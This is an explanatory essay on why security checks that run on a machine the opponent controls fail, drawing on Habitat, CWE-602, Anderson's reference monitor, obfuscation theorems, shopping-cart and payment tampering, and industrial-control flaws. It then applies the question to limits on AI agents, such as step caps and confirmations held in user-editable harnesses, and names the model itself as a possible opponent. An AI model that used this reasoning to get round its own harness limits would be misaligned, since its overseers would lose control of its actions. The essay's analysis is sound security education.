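# Why client-side enforcement fails in security engineering, and which limits on AI agents share the weakness

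## Clients, servers and the rule against trusting the client

Client-side enforcement means relying on software that runs on the user's own machine to enforce a rule. An online shop does this if only code in the buyer's browser prevents an order for a negative number of shirts, as does a film player that blocks copying. Security engineers have long held that such enforcement shouldn't be relied on against a user who wants to break the rule, because the user can change the software. The same question now arises with AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps by operating other software. Developers and customers limit what these agents may do on their own, and some of those limits are in programs that the user can edit.

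### Who controls which machine

Most networked software has a client and a server. The client is the program or machine on the user's side of a connection, which the user can inspect and change. The server is the machine on the other side, run by the party that sets the rules. The division was particularly clear in Habitat, an online world that Lucasfilm built in the 1980s for the Commodore 64 home computer. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, by two of its developers (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990), describes a "frontend" on the player's computer that drew the scene and turned the player's commands into requests. A central "backend" kept the state of the world, enforced its rules and sent updates to each frontend.

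Clients include more than home computers and browsers. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), a guide from the engineering association IEEE, also includes phone apps and the embedded software in cars, pacemakers and home appliances. It treats even requests from a business partner's systems as client software in some sense. In all these cases, the party that sets the rule does not run the client's machine.

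An enforcement point is the place where a request is allowed or refused, which can be some way from where the user sees the rule. A greyed-out button displays a rule, but the enforcement point is whatever code would still stop the request if somebody sent it without the button. It doesn't have to be a server in the traditional sense. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, dropped the term "server-side" from version 4.0 of its verification standard, which IssueHunt reproduces. The standard now uses the term trusted enforcement point, "regardless of location", because modern services spread their checks over many components and some users' devices contain a part that the service can trust.

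The opponent is whoever the rule is meant to restrain, criminal or not. It may be a paying customer who wants a second copy of a film, or an outsider with no account. With AI, it may be the model itself.

### Two versions of the rule

The best-known wording of the rule comes from designers of online games. Raph Koster, the lead designer of *Ultima Online*, included "Never trust the client" in *The Laws of Online World Design*, his list of the profession's rules of thumb, and gave the reason: "The client is in the hands of the enemy." According to Koster's site, he put the list online on 9 October 1998 and extended it twice that year. A 1999 reprint already includes this law. Bartle (2013) reports in *Old Laws* that he has his students pick the five most important laws every year, and that most groups choose this one.

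Koster gathered the laws largely from a mailing list for designers of multi-user games, and he concedes that the record of who first stated most of them is lost. A decade after the laws appeared, Koster (2008) wrote in *How to hack an MMO* that the phrase about the enemy may have started with Kelton Flinn, another designer of online games, and that many people probably arrived at it independently.

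Habitat's developers certainly had the idea earlier. Their "prime directive", as Morningstar and Farmer call it, was that the backend must "not assume the validity of anything a player computer tells it". This meant Habitat could not let joystick skill decide a fight, because a player might alter the frontend to report a hit that never happened. Designers who made exceptions tended to regret them. Habitat players cheated in exactly the places where the developers had relaxed the directive, and Koster recalls that *Ultima Online* players blocked the message meant to darken its dungeons.

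Professional software reviewers are more likely to know the rule by its number, CWE-602, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains this public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure. *CWE-602*, titled "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security", describes a product whose server relies on the client to carry out a mechanism meant to protect the server. MITRE's full record of the entry dates the first submission to May 2007, and from April 2008 to January 2009 the title began with "Design Principle Violation". MITRE has since dropped the prefix but still calls the weakness a fundamental design flaw. A bug is an error in the code, whereas a flaw, as Arce and colleagues use the word, is a mistake in the design, which can remain even when programmers implement that design correctly.

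Under Koster's law, designers should put nothing on the client. MITRE's entry is narrower because it concerns mechanisms that protect a server, and that server could repeat the client's check. MITRE's remedy can't be applied to a film sold on disc, because the film is already in the opponent's hands and there is no server to repeat the check.

### Changing somebody else's address

MITRE illustrates the entry with a small program for updating the address in a user's record. The server accepts two commands. AUTH carries a username and a password, and the server reports whether they match. CHANGE-ADDRESS carries a username and a new address, and the server writes the address into that user's record.

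The client that comes with the product sends these commands in the proper order. It asks the user for a name, a password and the new address, opens a connection and sends AUTH. If the server replies "success", the client sends CHANGE-ADDRESS; otherwise it prints an error message. Anyone who tests the product with this client will conclude that it works, since a wrong password never leads to a changed address.

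The flaw is in the server. When AUTH arrives, the server checks the password and sends back the result. If the password is wrong, it leaves the connection open so the user can try again. When CHANGE-ADDRESS arrives, the server checks only the format of the address and, if it is well formed, saves it to the database. The server never checks whether the sender has logged in. It accepts the command itself as proof of login, because the official client would send it only after a successful login.

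An attacker can therefore copy the client, delete the line that sends AUTH, enter another person's username and send CHANGE-ADDRESS alone. The server checks that the address is well formed and updates the victim's record. The attacker does not need to guess a password, break any encryption or even use the client, because any program that can open a connection and send a line of text will do.

MITRE's record labels the client code "Good" and the server code "Bad", even though the attacker tampers with the client. The client's check is correct as far as it goes, but the server is wrong to depend on it. The designer assumes that clients will always call the server's functions in the same order, an assumption that Arce and colleagues list as common.

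MITRE advises developers to repair the program by duplicating on the server every security check that the client performs. In this example, the server would record which user has logged in on each connection. The record starts empty, and only a successful AUTH fills it. When CHANGE-ADDRESS arrives, the server refuses the command if the record is still empty or if its username differs from the one in the command. Without the second check, a customer could log in under her own name and then change her neighbour's address.

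The server should handle both authentication and authorization. Authentication verifies who is making a request. Authorization, in the definition OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* adopts, verifies that this person is allowed to have the requested action carried out. OWASP's *2.4 Server side enforcement* says the server's interface must check that the client has authenticated.

After the repair, the attacker can still edit the client and send CHANGE-ADDRESS, but the server will refuse it. The original check can stay in the client. MITRE sees some use in it because it gives honest users quick feedback on typing mistakes and spares the server a little work. It can also help detect attacks, because if the server receives input that the official client would have rejected, somebody has probably bypassed the client.

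### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The theory behind the rule is older than the home computer. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same machines, and it commissioned a panel to work out how. The resulting report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), treated a "malicious user" with a legitimate account and the ability to write and run programs as the main threat. Guards and locked doors do not help against such a person, who already has access to the system.

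Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach a piece of data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the user behind the program may do. The list amounts to a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permissions such as READ or WRITE in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that puts the idea into practice:

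1. It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worth nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the checks suspended, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

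The report then checked a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, against the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read from or write to a device, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

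In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder named the second requirement "complete mediation" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and the term is still used. It means that the system checks every access to every object. MITRE's address server fails this requirement because it checks one command but not the next. A check that exists only in the client also cannot be tamper-proof, however well it is written, because the attacker controls the copy that runs.

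The reference monitor in Anderson's report also depends on someone having reliably identified the users and physically secured the machine. The Air Force could put its computers in a guarded room and give the users terminals. A company that sells software, films or game consoles has to put part of the system in the hands of its customers, who may be the attackers.

### The parts of an AI agent

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Software uses the weights to compute a continuation of the text it receives. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests and receiving replies over the network. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them without going through a provider.

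The model's output has no effect until another program acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model can only request an action, by naming a tool and giving the details in a structured format. The harness is the program around the model that supplies the tools, carries out the requests and asks people for permission. The cycle of request, action and result is called the agent loop.

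Suppose a programmer asks an agent why a test of her software fails. With a model behind Anthropic's API, the loop runs as follows:

1. The harness sends the provider her question together with a list of the available tools, say one that reads files and one that runs commands.
2. The reply contains a request to run the test, and a field called the stop reason, which tells the harness that the model needs a tool.
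3. The harness runs the command on the programmer's machine.
4. The harness sends a new request with the original question, the model's reply and the output of the command.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until a reply carries a different stop reason, for instance that the model has finished, has reached a length limit or has refused.

In this arrangement, the harness sends the model a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far, including the tools' results. The model never receives the code behind the tools.

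A client tool is one that the customer's program executes, like the two in the example. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use involves client tools that customers define for their own databases and services. For some common jobs, such as running shell commands, editing files or controlling a desktop, Anthropic publishes a standard format and trains its models on it, but the customer's program still executes the tool.

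A server tool runs on the provider's own machines. Anthropic offers web search, page fetching and code execution as server tools. The provider runs the tool loop itself, so a single request from the customer may trigger several searches before any reply comes back. If the model reaches the loop's iteration limit, the provider returns an unfinished turn marked as paused, and the customer's program can send the conversation back so that the model continues.

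The agent acts on systems outside the harness and the provider, such as a mail service, a code repository or a bank. Each has a server with its own rules about who may do what. When the agent connects to a bank's server, the model, the harness and the customer are all part of the client.

### Common limits on what an agent does alone

An agency limit is any restriction on how far an AI system acts by itself. Five kinds are common.

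- A step cap ends a run after a set number of turns of the agent loop.
- A tool list fixes which operations the agent has at its disposal. An agent may have a tool for reading files, for example, and none for deleting them.
- A required confirmation holds up certain actions, such as a payment or a change to a live database, until a person approves them.
- A spending cap stops the agent when its costs reach a set sum. The costs may be charges for the use of the model or money that the agent pays out to others.
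- A trained refusal or pause is a habit that the developer has instilled in the weights, so that the model declines some tasks, or stops and asks before it goes further.

Only the last of these is always enforced in the same place. A step cap can be a counter in the customer's harness or, like the iteration limit on Anthropic's server tools, a counter on the provider's machines. A confirmation can be a dialog box that the harness shows the user, or a bank's hold on a payment until the account owner approves it on her phone.

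## Why a check fails on a machine its opponent controls

The malicious user in Anderson's report had an account on a computer that the Air Force ran, and he had to find a flaw in its operating system to get around its rules. People who own the computer don't need a flaw, because they can already read, copy and change whatever is on it, including any program meant to restrain them.

### Five ways past a local check

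A drawing program licensed for a single computer might read an identification number from the machine when it starts, such as the address of the network card, and close if that number differs from the one in the licence. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, calls this technique binding the software to a host. They wrote when most people still went online through a dial-up modem, and they considered binding the most important technique for protecting computer programs against copying.

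The owner's simplest way past the check is to delete it, so that the program starts up and opens a drawing without comparing anything. She can also keep the comparison but change its result, so that the program accepts any number. Both changes violate Anderson's first requirement, that the mechanism be tamper-proof. The second is harder to notice because the check still runs every time the program starts, so it would pass a test that looked only at whether the system always invokes the check.

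She can also leave the program alone and feed it false inputs. The check then compares the two numbers correctly, but the number from the machine is wrong. The program gets that number from a driver, the software that operates the network card, and the owner can install a driver that reports the licensed machine's number instead. Biddle and colleagues therefore say that strong binding requires both checking code that is hard to patch and a machine number that is hard to fake.

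A false input is best read as breaking the requirement that the reference monitor be tamper-proof, though this is less obvious. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces the US government's current wording of the requirements, describes a monitor that restricts access according to the identity of whoever is asking. If the opponent can supply that identity, the monitor can work perfectly and still give the wrong answer. On this reading, whatever supplies the monitor's inputs is part of the mechanism and must also be tamper-proof, which it isn't on a machine the opponent controls.

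A vendor can make deleting the check useless by encrypting the product and having the check release the key only when the numbers match. Without the check, the owner has only scrambled data. But a paying customer's machine must have the key whenever it decrypts anything, so that customer can extract the key and then decrypt without the check. This breaks complete mediation, because some access to the data no longer passes through the check.

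Biddle and colleagues thought this need for secrecy made films and music harder to protect than programs. A program bound to one machine only has to resist tampering, whereas a film player also has to protect a secret. They considered proposals for every player to include a detector for a hidden mark in copyrighted works. They called it naive to assume that the detectors' key, typically the same in all of them, would stay secret for long.

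Finally, the owner can replace the whole program. Any program that could send a line of text to MITRE's address server could take the place of the official client. Biddle and colleagues point out that a software detector has the same weakness, even if it is part of the operating system, because the owner can replace that too. The vendor's check may still be intact on the disk, but mediation fails again because the owner never runs it.

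Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to verify, does not help against any of this. The drawing program's check could be ten lines long, and the vendor could have a mathematical proof that it is correct. But the proof would apply only to the vendor's code, and the owner decides what code her machine runs.

### Hiding the check

An owner who wants to delete a check first has to find it, so vendors try to hide it. They obfuscate the program, rewriting it so that it does the same work but is very hard to follow. They may also add measures that hinder debuggers, the tools programmers use to watch a program as it runs. Arce and colleagues say these techniques delay the leak of sensitive material but vary widely in strength.

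Such methods have a poor record. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) compares them with the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and says that people regularly break both. In a non-technical essay, the computer scientist Barak describes a cycle in which somebody builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, somebody else breaks it and the industry builds another. He calls this "fuzzy" security because nobody states precisely what an attacker should be unable to do.

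Barak argues that testing can't make up for the missing definition. He imagines a function that usually returns the sum of two numbers. A developer could reasonably use it after many hours of tests without an error, since ordinary users will supply much the same inputs as the testers did. An attacker, however, looks for the odd input that nobody tried. Surviving a trial period is therefore very little evidence of how an obfuscated program will hold up against people who want to break it.

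In the 1990s, researchers met the same problem with mobile code, which is a program that its author sends to run on other people's computers. Suppose a traveller sends such a program around several airlines' servers to find the cheapest ticket. A dishonest airline could read the traveller's maximum price in the program's data, or delete the offers of its competitors. This is called the malicious-host problem. The traveller is in the software vendor's position, and the airline, which runs the machine, is in the customer's.

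A 1998 proposal showed that software could sometimes protect such a program, though many researchers had believed that only tamper-resistant hardware could. The sender encrypts the function that the program computes. The host applies the encrypted function to its own data without understanding the function, and returns an encrypted result that only the sender can decrypt. The method covered functions made up of additions and multiplications.

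*Cryptographic security for mobile code*, a reply to this line of work, points out that the method works only if the sender alone learns the result and the host learns nothing. If the host is to receive any output, the paper argues, the parties must place at least minimal trust in a third party. It proposes an independent service that performs some of the operations without learning anything about the computation, and describes a protocol that is practical for small functions.

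A copy-protected product always has to give the host some output. A customer buys a film to watch it and a drawing program to see her drawings, so a method that reveals nothing to her machine is of no use to the vendor. The independent service is effectively a server, because the host has to consult it and doesn't control it.

### What the obfuscation theorem proves

Cryptographers have long wanted a better way to hide how a program works than ad hoc obfuscation. Diffie and Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, wanted a "one-way compiler" that would turn a readable program into one that nobody could reverse-engineer. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives the full account of a 2001 proof that the strongest version of this goal is impossible.

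"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" defines an obfuscator as a procedure that turns a program P into a program O(P) with two properties. First, O(P) computes the same function as P without being enormously larger or slower. Second, O(P) is a "virtual black box", meaning that anything one can efficiently work out from its code, one could also efficiently work out by sending inputs to P and looking at the outputs. Customers have only that kind of access when a vendor keeps the program on a server, so a virtual black box would let vendors hand over a program without revealing more than if they had kept it.

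The proof is a counterexample made of two small programs. Choose two secret random strings, α and β, each k bits long.

- C takes a string x. It returns β if x = α, and otherwise k zeros.
- D takes the code of a program P. It runs P on α and returns 1 if the result is β, and otherwise 0.

Someone who can only query C will almost certainly see only zeros. To get another answer she would have to guess α, and if k is 128 there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. Querying D doesn't help, since she would have to submit a program that returns β on α, and she knows neither string. As far as she can tell, C might be a program Z that returns zeros for every input.

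Someone who holds the code of D and of a second program, either C or Z, can tell which one she has by running D on it once. D returns 1 for C and 0 for Z, unless β happens to be all zeros, which has a 1-in-2^k chance. Obfuscating the programs doesn't prevent this, because the obfuscated C still returns β on α, which is all D checks, and the attacker doesn't need to understand the code of either program to run the test.

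The proof joins C and D into a single program with a switch that selects which one to run. The attacker separates them and runs D on C. If a program accepts only inputs of a fixed size, the obfuscated C may be too big to give to D, so the proof uses encryption to let D test C piece by piece. Barak and colleagues trace all their impossibility proofs to the fact that someone who holds a program has a short description of a function and can perform computations on that description, while someone with only query access has no such description.

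The paper also proves stronger versions of the result. It constructs a family of programs whose original source code anyone can rebuild from any program that does the same thing, in time roughly quadratic in that program's running time. No efficient method can recover the source code from query access alone, or even predict one particular bit of the code noticeably better than chance. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or is allowed occasional errors. The paper also constructs encryption and signature schemes that are secure by the standard definitions, but whose secret key anyone can compute from any program that uses it.

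The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but it doesn't show that no program can be obfuscated. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and no drawing program needs to take its own code as input. They leave open whether obfuscation might work for some restricted class of useful programs, and say that a weaker kind could still help to protect software. However, if factoring large numbers is hard, for instance, the counterexample fits into very simple circuits, so restricting the class to simple programs won't help much.

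The theorem doesn't prove that hiding a particular check is hopeless, but the vendor has no general guarantee that hiding it will work. An obfuscated licence check is therefore one of the fuzzy methods, which work only until somebody breaks them.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker definitions that their proof doesn't rule out. The most important is indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if someone obfuscates one of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one it was. This hides how the program works but not a secret that every program computing that function would reveal, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

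For years nobody could build such an obfuscator on assumptions that other cryptographers trusted. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to do it for all programs of reasonable size, assuming that four mathematical problems are sufficiently hard. Two of the four involve solving linear equations with random errors added.

Nobody can use these constructions yet because they are too slow. According to Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), their running time grows faster than the tenth power of the security parameter, which measures how hard a scheme is to break and which cryptographers usually set at 100 or 120. Buterin estimates that running one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. The essay also describes a faster design, diamond iO, but it relies on less tested assumptions and is still infeasible to run.

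A third approach, local mixing, adds junk throughout a program's logic and repeatedly replaces small parts with equivalent ones. Nobody has proved that breaking it is as hard as solving a known hard problem. In *Obfuscation (Part III)*, Buterin (2026) calls it a "wild and risky bet" that "sits on a graveyard of failed attempts at white-box cryptography", which tries to hide a key inside code that the opponent can read.

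Even if one of these methods becomes fast enough, anyone can still copy an obfuscated program, as Buterin notes, so it can't by itself keep track of things like money. A trial version that allows ten free runs has the same weakness. The machine's owner can copy the whole program before the first run and restore the copy after the tenth, without knowing where the counter is, and the program can't detect this.

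False inputs also work against obfuscated programs. Even if the drawing program were a perfect black box, it would still open on any machine that reported the licensed number. An attacker who can't see inside the program can still see which inputs make it work and supply them. Obfuscation can protect a secret or make a check hard to remove, but it doesn't give the vendor control over the machine that runs the program.

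### Break once, break everywhere

Since any of these attacks takes effort, the practical question is whether the effort is worth it. A simple model helps. Let C be the one-off cost of working out a break, n the number of users who share it, u the further cost to each user of applying it, and v the value of the break to each user. For the group as a whole, the break is worthwhile when its total cost, C + nu, is less than its total value, nv. Dividing by n gives the condition for each user:

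C/n + u < v

Suppose that C is $500,000 and v is $50. These figures, like those in the table, are illustrative and don't describe any real product.

| Users who share the break (n) | Each user's share of C | Cost per user if u is near zero | Cost per user if u is $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,200 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $700 |
| 100,000 | $5 | $5 | $205 |

With u near zero, a lone user would spend $500,000 to gain $50, and a thousand users splitting the cost would each pay $500, ten times what the break is worth to them. At 100,000 users, each pays only $5. The break becomes worthwhile above C/(v − u) users, here 10,000. If the vendor doubles the effort needed to find the break, this threshold rises to 20,000, which is still too low to protect a product with millions of customers.

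If u is $200, the break is never worthwhile, however many people share it, because each pays at least $200 for something worth $50. Better hiding mostly raises C. To raise u, a vendor has to make every user do something costly. Owners of some games consoles, for example, had to open the device and solder in a chip.

Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if a break of one client works on all others of its kind, and strong if the knowledge gained from breaking one client is useless on the others. In the model, every user of a perfectly strong system must incur C again. Their standard example of a weak system is DVD encryption, where the code that broke it spread on websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts.

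When data has to be on a client, Arce and colleagues advise designers not to use the same secret on every client and to give whatever they store there an expiry date. A break then works for fewer people and for less time. Pay-television companies do something similar when they change their broadcast keys every few seconds. Biddle and colleagues observe that such a company's exposure to piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a key. Cable operators are therefore safer than satellite operators, because they can more cheaply send different signals to different customers.

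This kind of strength protects a service better than it protects a film. If the drawing program gives each customer a different secret, breaking one copy may not help someone who owns another. But a customer who extracts a film from one player can share it, and people who download it don't need to break anything. Biddle and colleagues assume that some users will always manage this with any widely sold work. Very few such users are needed, since measurements of one file-sharing network of the time showed that a tiny fraction of its computers supplied most of the files.

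The model assumes that users split C among themselves, which isn't always true. A hobbyist may do the work for pleasure and give the result away, leaving users with only u. At the other extreme, a single criminal or government for whom a break is worth millions can pay C alone. A designer therefore has to consider who the opponents are before relying on an average v.

### What a server can do that a client cannot

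A server can withhold something that the user needs. For example, the address that MITRE's attacker wants to change is in a database on another machine. Biddle and colleagues describe the same arrangement in pay television, where customers can't access channels they haven't paid for. But they note that once a subscriber receives a channel, she can do almost anything with it. At the time, a video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to record programmes and share them.

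Checking the licence with a server isn't enough by itself. Suppose the drawing program contacts the vendor's server each time it starts and opens only if the server confirms that the licence is valid. The program still runs on the owner's machine, so she can change the reply or redirect the request to her own server, which always confirms the licence. The vendor gets much better protection if the reply contains something the program can't work without, such as a finished drawing computed on the server.

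A server's operator can also repair it without asking the users, and every later request gets the repaired version. But an owner who has broken a check on their own machine has good reason to refuse an update that would restore it. Vendors do design some copy protection to be updated, but Biddle and colleagues thought this was hopeless for watermark detectors built into hardware. They expected the detectors to fail within days of release, while customers would keep the equipment for years.

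Being able to repair a system doesn't ensure that the repairs are good. According to Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, Anderson's panel learned that when vendors patched their systems after each successful test attack, the repairs usually introduced new flaws, which the testers quickly exploited. Anderson adds that no known team of such testers had ever failed to break into a system. These break-ins happened on machines that their operators controlled. Putting a check on a server makes it possible to meet the three requirements, but the operator still has to make sure that the check meets them.

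A server's operator can also record and count repeated attempts, because each one arrives as a request. On her own machine, an owner can attack a check as many times as she likes, restoring a fresh copy after every failure, and nobody else will know. Arce and colleagues mention the daily withdrawal limit at a cash machine. The bank can enforce this limit because it keeps the running total itself, so a customer can't reset it the way the owner of a trial version resets her ten free runs. The records need protection too, and Irvine lists the safety of the audit trail among the problems her students have to solve.

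Lastly, a server can revoke access. Arce and colleagues warn that a system without revocation is vulnerable to people with outdated permissions, such as an employee who has left the company. The operator can close one account without affecting the others. An expiry date enforced only by the client is weaker, because the client checks it against a clock that its owner can set. But revocation affects only future requests, so a subscriber who loses her account keeps every film she has already recorded.

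## Servers that believed the client: web forms, industrial equipment and online games

A server's operator gains these advantages only if the server checks what clients send. For decades, designers of web shops, factory equipment and games have left out those checks, usually because the official client never sent anything wrong.

### Prices in the order form

A web form can contain hidden fields, which the browser doesn't display but sends back along with whatever the customer typed. In the late 1990s, many shopping programs used them to hold each item's name, weight and price, so the shop's server received the price from the customer's machine.

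*Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications* (2000), an alert from Internet Security Systems, identified eleven programs that accepted whatever price the customer's browser sent. A customer could save the order page, edit the price, open the altered page in her browser and submit it. The program then added the item to her cart at the new price and recorded that price in its database or on the emailed invoice. She could also change a hidden discount or a price that the shop had put in a link.

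Several of the programs tried to reject forms from outside the shop by checking the referrer, a line in which the browser gives the address of the page that led to the request. But they accepted requests with no referrer, and Internet Explorer 5 sent none for a page opened from disk. Requiring a referrer would have made the attack harder but not stopped it, because the customer can forge that line too.

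ISS told shops to upgrade their software or, if they couldn't, to check the price of each item in every completed order. A shop that charged cards immediately might notice a changed price too late. The alert also cited a technique by Lincoln Stein that leaves the price in the form. The server computes a checksum from the form's contents and a secret key, then recomputes it when the form comes back. A customer can still edit the price, but she can't produce the matching checksum without the key.

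Eight of the eleven vendors had changed their programs by the time the alert appeared. One of these programs was Cart32, and in May 2000 Levy (2000) noted on the Bugtraq security mailing list a new report of the same or a similar flaw in it. In November 2002, a user called whitehat2004 described the hidden-field trick again in a post to the list titled *Well known flaw in web cart software remains wide open*. eWeek's *E-Commerce Insecurity* quotes an estimate that a third of shopping programs at online retailers were vulnerable. The estimate came from the head of a company that sold security software, so it may be high. The article also reports that many shops didn't know they were vulnerable, in some cases because outside contractors had built their sites.

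### Paying through another company

The problem became harder when shops began sending customers to PayPal, Amazon or Google to pay. The shop and the payment company each have a server, but the customer's browser carries many of the messages between them. *How to Shop for Free Online* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) examines what a dishonest shopper could do in that position. The attacker it considers can send any request to either server, in any order, but can do nothing else.

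They began with two widely used shop programs, NopCommerce and Interspire, whose code they could read. With one of PayPal's payment methods, a NopCommerce purchase went as follows:

1. The shop saved the order as unpaid and gave the browser the order number and the amount due.
2. The browser passed both to PayPal, where the shopper paid.
3. The browser returned to the shop with a transaction number.
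4. The shop asked PayPal directly for the details of that transaction, found the order and marked it as paid.

The shopper could change the amount in step 2. By step 4 the shop had the true price in its database and had received the amount paid from PayPal, but it never compared the two. In a test shop, the researchers bought a $17.76 item for $1.76, and the shop's invoice showed that the customer had paid in full.

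Wang and colleagues set out what a shop must establish before it marks an order as paid. Every condition failed somewhere:

| What the shop must establish | Systems that failed to | What a shopper could do |
|---|---|---|
| The amount paid equals the price | NopCommerce with PayPal Standard; JR.com with Amazon | Choose her own price |
| The money went to this shop | NopCommerce with Amazon Simple Pay | Pay her own seller account |
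| The payment was for this order | Interspire with PayPal Express and with Google Checkout | Pay for cheap goods and receive expensive ones |
| The payment counts only once | Interspire with PayPal Standard; Buy.com with PayPal Express | Use one payment for several orders |
| Somebody paid at all | Interspire with Amazon Simple Pay | Forge the confirmation |

Digital signatures reveal any alteration, as Stein's checksum does, but they didn't prevent these attacks. NopCommerce and Amazon signed all the messages that passed through the browser during payment. But the attacker could open his own seller account at Amazon, pay himself, and have Amazon send the signed confirmation to the victim's shop. The shop accepted it because the confirmation was genuine and the shop didn't check who had received the money.

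Amazon had made a worse mistake in the code it gave merchants for checking its signatures. Each message included the web address of the certificate to check it against, and the code accepted any address. An attacker could sign a false confirmation and include the address of their own certificate.

The researchers then placed at least eight orders with real shops, on a lawyer's advice, and made sure that no shop lost money. Only one shop noticed a problem, writing after it had confirmed the order to say that the payment was $9.74 short. Its low order number, 175, suggested that someone had spotted the shortfall by hand. Buy.com sent an alcohol tester that the researchers had not paid for. When they reported this, customer service replied that its records showed a payment of $5.99.

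All the affected companies fixed the flaws. Amazon released new code 15 days after the report and announced that its servers would stop accepting requests from the old code 40 days later, so merchants could not ignore the update. Proving that no flaws remained was harder. In the part of Interspire's code that the researchers modelled, an automatic verifier found every flaw they had found by hand, as well as new ones, but it couldn't rule out attacks that used longer sequences of requests. The checkout ran on a server, but it did not meet Anderson's requirement that a mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

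### Logins that only the operator's program checked

Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical machinery, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. A controller beside the machine reads sensors and drives motors or valves, while staff watch and adjust the machine from programs on other computers. In this report, the controller or central control system is the server, and the staff's program is the client.

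In 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study disclosing 56 vulnerabilities in ten vendors' products. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) describes how the researchers recorded the traffic between each product and its client, reverse-engineered the software to learn what the messages meant, and tested which messages the product would act on. They found at least one trivial vulnerability in every product. Vendors disputed some of the findings, and more than ten disagreements were never resolved.

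Most of the flaws in the study involved mistakes other than client-side enforcement, such as passwords sent unencrypted or equipment that accepted altered software. But Wetzels and Hassanien (2023) put client-side authentication first among the recurring design errors when they looked back on the project in *Concluding OT:ICEFALL*. By then, the project had grown to 61 vulnerabilities and 13 vendors.

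Their main example is Siemens WinCC OA, a system that supervises industrial plants and may control a power station or a waterworks. Its components communicate in an older format that has no login of its own. In the default setup before version 3.17, the operator's program fetched the login details from the system's database and checked the password itself. An attacker who could reach the system over the network could skip that program and send commands in the older format. MITRE's address server has the same flaw.

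CISA's *Siemens WinCC OA*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, though the agency knew of no public exploit targeting it. Customers have to fix it themselves by switching on either server-side authentication or Kerberos, in which a separate trusted server confirms users' identities. Wetzels and Hassanien report that some customers still use client-side authentication because it is the preferred option for letting staff log in once for several systems.

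Moving the login to the server can also go wrong, as it did with Schneider Electric's controllers. Their format for engineering commands originally had no authentication, and the company then tried several client-side versions. In a later design, the controller and the client exchanged random numbers, which the client used to "sign" its commands. The numbers crossed the network openly and the signature involved no secret, so anyone listening could sign commands too. Some Emerson and Honeywell equipment checked a password, but then trusted all messages from the same network address, which an attacker can forge.

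A physical switch on the controller can block new programs while the plant is running, and nobody can operate it over the network. Wetzels and colleagues found separate settings for running and programming on only 17% of devices. Even on those devices, an attacker can wait until maintenance staff turn the switch to the programming setting, because none of the controllers checked who had written the new program.

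About three-quarters of the product families had a security certificate. Forescout blames vague standards, narrow evaluations and a focus on testing whether features work. A client-side login would pass a test of whether it works, and so would MITRE's address program.

### What games can and can't move to the server

Online games faced more determined attackers than most factories did. In a conference talk, Koster warned designers that players would release easy-to-use programs to bypass anything enforced on the client, so once one player broke a restriction, everyone could get around it.

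Many designers responded by making the server authoritative, as Habitat's was meant to be, so that only the server's version of the game counts. When a player fires, the server works out whether the gun is loaded and whether the shot hits. It ignores any hits or gold coins that the client reports on its own. Clients often predict the server's result so that movement looks smooth, and correct the display when the prediction is wrong.

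This stops players from inventing results, but the client still needs information to draw the scene. If the client has the position of an enemy behind a wall, a cheating program can read that position from memory and show it. The darkness in *Ultima Online*'s dungeons had the same weakness, because the client already had what it needed to draw them brightly lit. According to Koster, players who blocked the message that darkened the dungeons gained a great advantage.

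A server can withhold the positions of enemies the player can't see, except those about to come into view, because messages take time to arrive. Suppose an enemy runs towards a corner at 6 metres per second and the delay is 100 milliseconds. If the server waits until the enemy comes into view, he will have run another 60 centimetres before he appears on the player's screen. To avoid this, the server has to send his position while he is still behind the corner, and a cheating program can use it to reveal him early. Some strategy games can't withhold any positions, because every player's machine simulates the whole battle and therefore holds the whole map.

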